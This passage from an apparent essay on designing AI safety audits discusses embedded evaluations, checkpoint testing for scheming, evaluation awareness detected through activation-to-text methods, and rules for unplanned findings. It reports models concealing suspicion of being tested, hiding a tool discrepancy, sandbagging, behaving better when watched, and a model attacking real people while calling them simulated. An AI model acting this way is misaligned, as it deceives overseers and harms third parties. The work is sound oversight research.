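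Apollo negotiated different limits on publication. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), this right to explain the conditions of its work was an essential part of the agreement.

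Critics thought the pilot fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She wanted interviews because employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

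### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed to. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said the company was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both.

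Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced and was insufficient to assess Apollo's claims. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It therefore accepted the work knowing that access would be limited, and the dispute is over how much more limited it became.

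The two statements may be closer than they sound, because Meinke was describing the full scope as he understood OpenAI to see it, while Chen was describing the access OpenAI meant to give at the start. In November, OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage, along with training data, evaluation results and monitoring records. Access to a single model is hard to reconcile with the plural "models", unless OpenAI meant to add others later. But "selected" doesn't specify how many, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement how much access Apollo should have had by December.

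Registering the scope would have made this easy to check. For each claim, the parties could have listed the training runs, checkpoints and records Apollo would see, OpenAI's deadline for providing them, and the minimum evidence Apollo would need to give a verdict. For the claim about training, the minimum might be the reward signals and training tasks from all of one named model's post-training. For the claim about internal use, it might be a fixed share of all agent transcripts from a particular month.

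OpenAI and Apollo could also have agreed on what Apollo would report if OpenAI supplied less than the full list. With access to only one part of one model's training, Apollo could assess the first claim for that part alone. It would have to mark the other three claims as "not evaluated", one of the four outcomes in the protocol by Ning and colleagues. Readers would be less likely to miss three claims marked this way than a paragraph on limitations. The agreement would also give OpenAI a defence if it had supplied everything on the list.

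Some of these details are trade secrets, but the parties could have published a hash of the list and given a copy to the board's safety committee. When the dispute began, the committee could have compared the list with what Apollo had received. OpenAI's announcement covers oversight and dispute resolution, but Meinke still went to social media. That choice may reflect the value of public pressure as much as the quality of the procedure.

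A registered scope couldn't force OpenAI to hand anything over, and the two sides might have registered a poor one. Evaluators who have never worked inside a company also can't know in advance everything they will need. Transluce's approach would help with that, because the parties could fix a minimum at the start and record every later request. Apollo could then ask for more without anyone disputing the original minimum.

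### Why the finished model may be too late to test

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides this from them. This objection would apply even to a perfectly run final audit.

Apollo thinks a scheming model would need two properties to escape detection. It would have to be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it did nothing obviously wrong while people were watching. Its reasoning would also have to be obscure enough that investigators couldn't work out what it would do in other situations. If either property were missing, investigators could find robust evidence of the scheming.

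A model might lack one of these properties halfway through training and have both by the end. For example, it might reason openly about gaming its training at one checkpoint and later stop, because training had removed such reasoning from view or the model had internalised it. Only an auditor with the earlier checkpoint could catch this.

Developers' repairs might speed this up. A developer that sees worrying reasoning in training might add examples of better reasoning and continue training. Apollo accepts that each such step can be entirely reasonable. But over many rounds, the developer selects for a model that no longer shows the warning sign, which is close to training on the sign directly. MacDermott's example had the same problem, but here it can happen without anyone deciding to train on the test.

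Suppose half of all training runs produce a model with a hidden flaw, and a test at a checkpoint flags 90% of the flawed models and none of the harmless ones. When the test flags a model, the developer trains it further, which removes the flaw half the time and otherwise only hides it from the test. Out of 1,000 runs, 500 produce harmless models and 50 produce flawed models that the test misses. Of the 450 models that the test flags, further training repairs 225 and leaves 225 with a flaw that the test no longer detects.

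All 1,000 models now pass the same final test, but 27.5% of them still have a flaw. Someone who saw only the final result, and knew that the test catches 90% of flaws, would put the chance of a flaw at about 9%. A record of the alarms and repairs would let readers separate the models that never set off an alarm, which have a 9% chance of a flaw, from those that did, which have a 50% chance. These numbers are invented, and real repairs may work far more often than half the time, but the final audit can't measure how often they do.

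Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment that would provide this record. In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test intermediate versions of the model. In a data inspection, they examine its training data. In a process review, they read a log of the problems the developer saw during training and how it responded. Apollo expects developers worried about their secrets to find a process review much easier than a data inspection, but admits that nobody knows yet how much repair is too much.

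Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds reasons to embed evaluators, none of which depend on scheming models changing during training. A developer may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, and some of the worst harm could happen during that period. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a finished model may recognise that it is being tested. The Hugging Face break-in, which no final audit could have prevented, supports the first two points because the model was unreleased and OpenAI wasn't monitoring it.

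The argument about scheming is weaker. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself. But a developer could find a log of repairs useful without accepting the whole argument.

A protocol that covers only the finished model is too narrow. Auditors could register a set of tests in advance and have the developer run them on every checkpoint as well as on the final version. Apollo describes something close to this, in which the evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests and the developer returns the transcripts. It thinks developers could start doing this immediately, but it prefers letting evaluators query the checkpoints directly so that they can follow up on what they find.

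Testing every checkpoint has a drawback that Apollo doesn't discuss, because the developer may adjust the training after each round until the tests are a poor basis for a final verdict. The auditors would therefore need to save a second set of tests for the finished model, as Carro and colleagues suggest. They would also need to register how a failed checkpoint affects the final decision. For example, they could register that if a checkpoint fails and a later one passes, the developer can't cite the final result as evidence of safety until an outsider has reviewed the repair.

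Checkpoint tests would be under less time pressure than a final audit, because the developer can run them while training continues. Final audits may also be getting more time. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before anyone can use a newly trained frontier model for research, compared with the 24 hours it set aside for Mythos Preview. An audit team could plausibly use those 14 days to train ten copies of the model with planted flaws and run a registered protocol on all of them.

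Auditors would still have to test the finished model, since the public will use that version. A flaw could also appear in the last round of training, after auditors had found none in any checkpoint.

### What the rules require

The nearest thing to a legal duty to set criteria in advance is the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must write down how they will decide whether a model's systemic risks, those serious enough to affect society at large, are acceptable. They normally do this by defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They also commit not to proceed unless the risks are acceptable by their own criteria.

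The tiers are based mainly on a model's capabilities, though companies may also include its tendencies. A developer could therefore comply without stating how an interpretability audit would affect its decision. It could also include the audit's decision rule in the same document, so that the rule would have a date and the EU's AI Office would read it.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet this code, and the framework also addresses California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. According to OpenAI, it applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, where the risk is that they get around human oversight.

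Neither the EU code nor California's law stops a company from changing its criteria. Signatories to the EU code have to keep a dated record of changes to their frameworks, with reasons. California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A developer that loosened a threshold to release a particular model would therefore have to explain the change publicly, but could do so after the release.

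In the United States, the newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the White House set dates on 3 December for putting the accord into practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November pilot as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

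The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, so an auditor who signs in December can't yet know what the company will have to satisfy. The contract could require both sides to register the audit's criteria after the standards are published and before the auditor sees any results from the next model.

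## What happens when an audit finds something its protocol did not foresee

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in early 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried a new method for turning the model's activations into readable text. The text suggested that the model sometimes thought it was being tested without saying so. A protocol registered much earlier could not have listed this method, and the auditors would have needed a rule for handling the result.

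### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes natural-language autoencoders, which compress their input into a short piece of English and then try to rebuild the input from that text.

The method uses two copies of the model under study. The researchers take the activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers reward the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor do this accurately, and train the reconstructor to be more accurate.

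Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as input, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text. The reconstructions captured 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after this stage, and 60% to 80% after the main training.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the English seems to carry most of the information.

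Invented details are a bigger problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. It made false claims about as often at the end of training as at the start. Its claims were more reliable when they described the general theme of a passage or when it repeated them at several neighbouring tokens. Auditors can check claims about a passage by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's beliefs this way.

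### Unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

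Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the researchers checked three predictions about when descriptions that refer to being tested should appear. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if an AI grader found such a reference in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the AI grader on 97% of them.

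The researchers first predicted that the model would show more awareness of being tested in evaluations than in real use. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using its coding tool also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat that 4% as a rough noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, however, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%, so a rate just above 5% in an evaluation is weak evidence of greater awareness than in real use.

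The other two predictions concerned changes to the model and to the prompts. When the researchers steered the activations towards the idea of being tested, measured awareness rose in all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they steered the other way. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations as ordinary requests, for example turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone puzzling over a lab result. Measured awareness was the same or lower in all 11, although several of the differences could be noise.

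This is good evidence that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, but it doesn't give the true level. On the blackmail test, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than those in which the model openly said it suspected a test, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a similar 50-token measurement on the same test, in which an activation oracle found very high rates of unspoken awareness. The oracle may have over-reported awareness, or the autoencoder may have missed a lot of it. An auditor who had registered only the oracle would have reported a very different figure from one who had registered only the autoencoder.

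Anthropic also tested whether the awareness affected behaviour by suppressing the internal directions that represent it. Suppressing one of them led to moderately more misaligned behaviour in its automated audits, mostly cooperation with users' misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The resulting rate was higher than Opus 4.5's normal rate but lower than Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing random directions had much less effect. Misbehaviour stayed near zero on the blackmail test and two similar ones.

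Anthropic offered two interpretations of the increase. The model might cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises a misuse attempt, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real ones. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* suggests that the second interpretation shouldn't be very difficult to test.

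### What a closed list would have done

If Anthropic had registered a closed list of the only methods that could affect the verdict, the autoencoder's results would have had no effect on the decision, however well the researchers had checked them. The company might still have learned about the unspoken awareness, because it could have put activation oracles on the list.

Some findings would have been much harder to anticipate and register a test for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions showed that the model was already representing the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language.

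An open list would not have settled what the awareness meant for the release. According to *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic's case included the claims that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from it. Unspoken awareness counts against the second claim, because a model that hides its goals has to notice when someone is looking for them. Anthropic could fairly reply that suppressing the awareness hardly changed the worst behaviours. But it doesn't appear to have published in advance how much awareness, or how large an effect, would have weakened its case.

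Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include the autoencoder's awareness check in future pre-release audits. Auditors can use a method for exploration in one audit, then register it for the next with a threshold and controls.

### How often models now suspect a test

Auditors writing a protocol can no longer call evaluation awareness unforeseen. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. The LessWrong post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results on Opus 4.6 because the model's evaluation awareness was too high.

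The figures for later models are even higher. AISI reported its latest tests on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

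AISI's 96% isn't comparable with the 43% Anthropic reported for the same model, because AISI may have counted runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test and then dismissed the idea. On Anthropic's stricter measure, the earlier models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored between 32% and 36%.

Neither figure measures how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. cheema also distinguishes awareness from evaluation invariance, which is how consistently a model behaves whether or not it suspects a test. A model could suspect a test every time and still be safe if the suspicion didn't change its behaviour, but Apollo's experience suggests that it often does. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm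 when researchers removed their awareness and less when they added it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internals, including the ability to steer them.

### How trials and journals deal with surprises

Investigators in a clinical trial use the registered main outcome to judge whether the treatment worked, but harms follow separate rules. They record patients' medical problems whether or not the trial was designed to study them, so they would record a case of liver failure even in a trial about blood pressure. In the United States and the European Union, the sponsor must report to the regulator any serious and unexpected reaction that it suspects the drug caused. The deadline is normally 15 days, or seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

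Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians, who can see each treatment group's results while the trial is running, which the investigators usually can't. The committee normally uses stopping limits that the trial's designers set in advance, which often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. It can also recommend stopping because of a harm nobody anticipated.

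The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows what can happen when researchers explain a harm away. The VIGOR trial, published in 2000, tested whether rofecoxib caused fewer ulcers and other serious stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. It did, but patients taking it had several times as many heart attacks. The investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the other group, which was reasonable because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But the trial had no placebo group, so it could not test this explanation.

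Rofecoxib stayed on sale for four more years. Then a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes in patients taking it as in those taking a placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Naproxen couldn't explain this result, because the comparison group wasn't taking it.

The standard guidance at journals that publish registered reports lets authors add analyses they didn't plan, for example because a new method appeared after the journal accepted the plan or because the data showed something unexpected. Authors must justify these analyses and report them in a separate section marked as exploratory, and they shouldn't base their conclusions entirely on that section. This works for a journal because readers can wait for another study. An audit leads to a decision about release,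 so auditors who only labelled an alarming finding "exploratory" could end up ignoring it.

### Freedom to look and freedom to excuse

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to change the scope of an audit as it proceeds, because important problems may emerge only partway through. They warn that if the scope is too narrow, a company can meet its commitments in form but not in substance. They also value unstructured attempts to break a model, which can expose failures that standard tests miss.

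In the same passage, they recommend registering evaluation protocols so that conclusions don't become after-the-fact rationalisations. They also recognise that overly rigid standards turn audits into box-ticking, while overly flexible ones let companies seek out auditors who will give favourable opinions and let auditors cut corners. They propose fixing general goals, letting practices change, and having an independent body oversee the auditors. That could work well over several years, but auditors who find something strange during an audit still need to know how it affects the verdict.

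Auditors can use the same flexibility to find a problem or to dismiss one. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report tool results accurately. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception when the model gave its answer, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

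They then used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside the model contribute to an answer. The graphs showed that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it more than on the tool. This supports their account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't mention 492, which was the worrying part. The benign reading may be correct, and the case is minor, but the researchers chose that reading after seeing the evidence.

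### A one-way rule

The way trials treat harms suggests a rule for audits. An unplanned finding may turn a pass into a hold, but never a fail into a pass. During a hold, the developer can't release the model until auditors have tested the finding on data they didn't use to discover it. If someone proposes a new analysis that would clear a failed model, the fail stands until that analysis succeeds on fresh data under a registered plan, or the model passes a new audit.

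Auditors can use any method at any time to raise a concern, which is the freedom Brundage and colleagues want. An unplanned finding can't by itself cause a model to fail the audit, which protects the developer. The auditors may have tried dozens of searches before something looked bad, so they have to show the problem appears again.

The rule treats alarms and excuses differently partly because auditors with a stake in the release have more reason to invent an excuse than an alarm. Another reason is that a false excuse can put a flawed model into public use, while a false alarm under this rule usually loses the developer some time.

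Plain mistakes should be handled separately. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a set opportunity to correct factual errors, with their responses on record. If the developer shows, for example, that the auditors loaded the wrong weights, the result is void. The auditors then rerun the registered protocol on the right weights, and neither side may infer what the result would have been.

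### An unplanned alarm

Under the invented protocol described earlier, a model fails if it sets off seven alarms in 200 conversations. The finished model sets off three, and the auditors flag nine of the ten copies with planted flaws, so the model passes. One auditor then runs a natural-language autoencoder on the same conversations, although the protocol doesn't mention it. In 60 of the 200, its descriptions suggest that the model took the question about hidden goals for a test.

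The auditors change the pass to a hold and write 400 new conversations, 200 in the old style and 200 that read like ordinary use. Before running any of them, they register how each result will affect the verdict. If the probe raises seven or more alarms in the realistic set, the model fails. If it raises six or fewer, and the autoencoder detects signs of suspicion in at most ten realistic conversations, the hold ends and the pass stands. Any other result is inconclusive. The auditors also have to run the planted-flaw copies on the new conversations, because the first controls measured the probe's detection rate only on the old ones.

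Suppose the autoencoder detects suspicion in 58 of the old-style conversations and eight of the realistic ones, while the probe raises four alarms in the old-style set and 14 in the realistic set. The model fails, because it lied more often when it was less likely to suspect a test. The original audit correctly measured how the model behaved under test conditions. If the probe had raised only three alarms in the realistic set, the developer would have had a much stronger clean result after a delay of perhaps a week or two.

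The realistic set is difficult to write because few ordinary users ask an assistant whether it has a hidden goal. The auditors might need to write a curious customer who asks halfway through a conversation about something else.

### An unplanned excuse

Suppose the finished model sets off nine alarms, so it fails. A staff member notices that in eight of the nine conversations, the model's written reasoning described the user as simulated, and argues that the model wasn't deceiving anyone because it didn't think anyone was there. Removing those eight conversations would leave one alarm in 192, a comfortable pass.

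AISI faced a more serious version of this problem in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. The targets were real people with no part in the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in a simulation to find out why the model did this. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid.

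Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. These results are evidence against the excuse that a model attacks because it thinks the targets are simulated. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

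The auditors in the invented case could run a similar check. They would write 200 new conversations with strong evidence that the user is real, register the same limit of seven alarms, and ask the model afterwards whether it thought the user was real. The fail would stand if the alarms exceeded the limit again, or if the model still said the users were simulated, because real customers would then face the same behaviour. The developer should get only one such attempt, because each new excuse for a retest gives a flawed model another chance to pass by luck.

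Auditors sometimes have good evidence for explaining away a finding. Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities, by looking for tasks on which an earlier snapshot had done clearly better than a later one. It found eight such tasks among about 200. On three of them, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the later snapshots had refused more often, and a version of the model without its harmlessness safeguards did not refuse and scored highly. This supports the explanation that refusals caused the lower scores on those three tasks.

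On two other tasks of this kind, refusals were rare and Anthropic had no clear explanation for the lower scores. After "a cursory investigation", it attributed them to harmless variation. This is quite possibly right, since a few of 200 tasks could show a drop by chance. Under a one-way rule, though, Anthropic could not have closed the question until someone reran the snapshots on those two tasks.

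### What the rule costs

The most obvious drawback of putting a model on hold after an unforeseen finding is delay. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models that pass their planned audits have a flaw. Auditors then run 20 unplanned searches on each model, and each search has a 10% chance of flagging a flawed model and a 2% chance of flagging a harmless one. If the searches are independent and any flag puts a model on hold, about 44 flawed models and 316 harmless ones would be held, so almost nine in ten holds would delay a harmless model.

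Suppose also that the follow-up test on fresh data fails 80% of flawed models and 2% of harmless ones. It would stop 35 of the 44 flawed models and about six harmless ones, reducing the number of flawed models released from 50 to about 15. That may be worthwhile for a dangerous model but not for a minor update.

Requiring more evidence before a hold would make the tradeoff much better. The auditors could require a second method to support the finding, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues often did with the autoencoder. If the second method confirmed 70% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones, the auditors would hold only 37 harmless models and still hold 38 flawed ones. The improvement would be smaller if the two methods tended to make the same mistakes.

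Some holds could also last indefinitely. If in 96% of runs Mythos 5.2 considers whether it is being evaluated, auditors can't require proof that the model suspects nothing before they lift a hold. They could instead test whether the suspicion affects its behaviour by suppressing its internal representation of being tested, and register how much more misbehaviour they will accept than random steering produces. Anthropic has already run this comparison on Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's blackmail test, however, suppression nearly eliminated spoken awareness, but the rate of unspoken awareness stayed fairly high.

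More troubling, the developer has a reason to stop auditors from looking further once a model has passed its registered tests, because more searching can only hurt the case for release. A manager could cut the audit short, withhold a new tool or tell the auditors to stick to the protocol. The report would then contain no unplanned findings because nobody had looked for any.

The protocol could therefore require a minimum amount of open-ended searching, such as 100 hours by people outside the launch team, with access to the model's activations and any tool they choose. The auditors would log every search, including those that found nothing, so readers could judge how surprising a single alarm was. If the developer cut the time or the access, the auditors would record a missing check, which makes the audit inconclusive under the invented protocol. Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports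 to list what the auditors excluded and why, including cases where the company denied them access.
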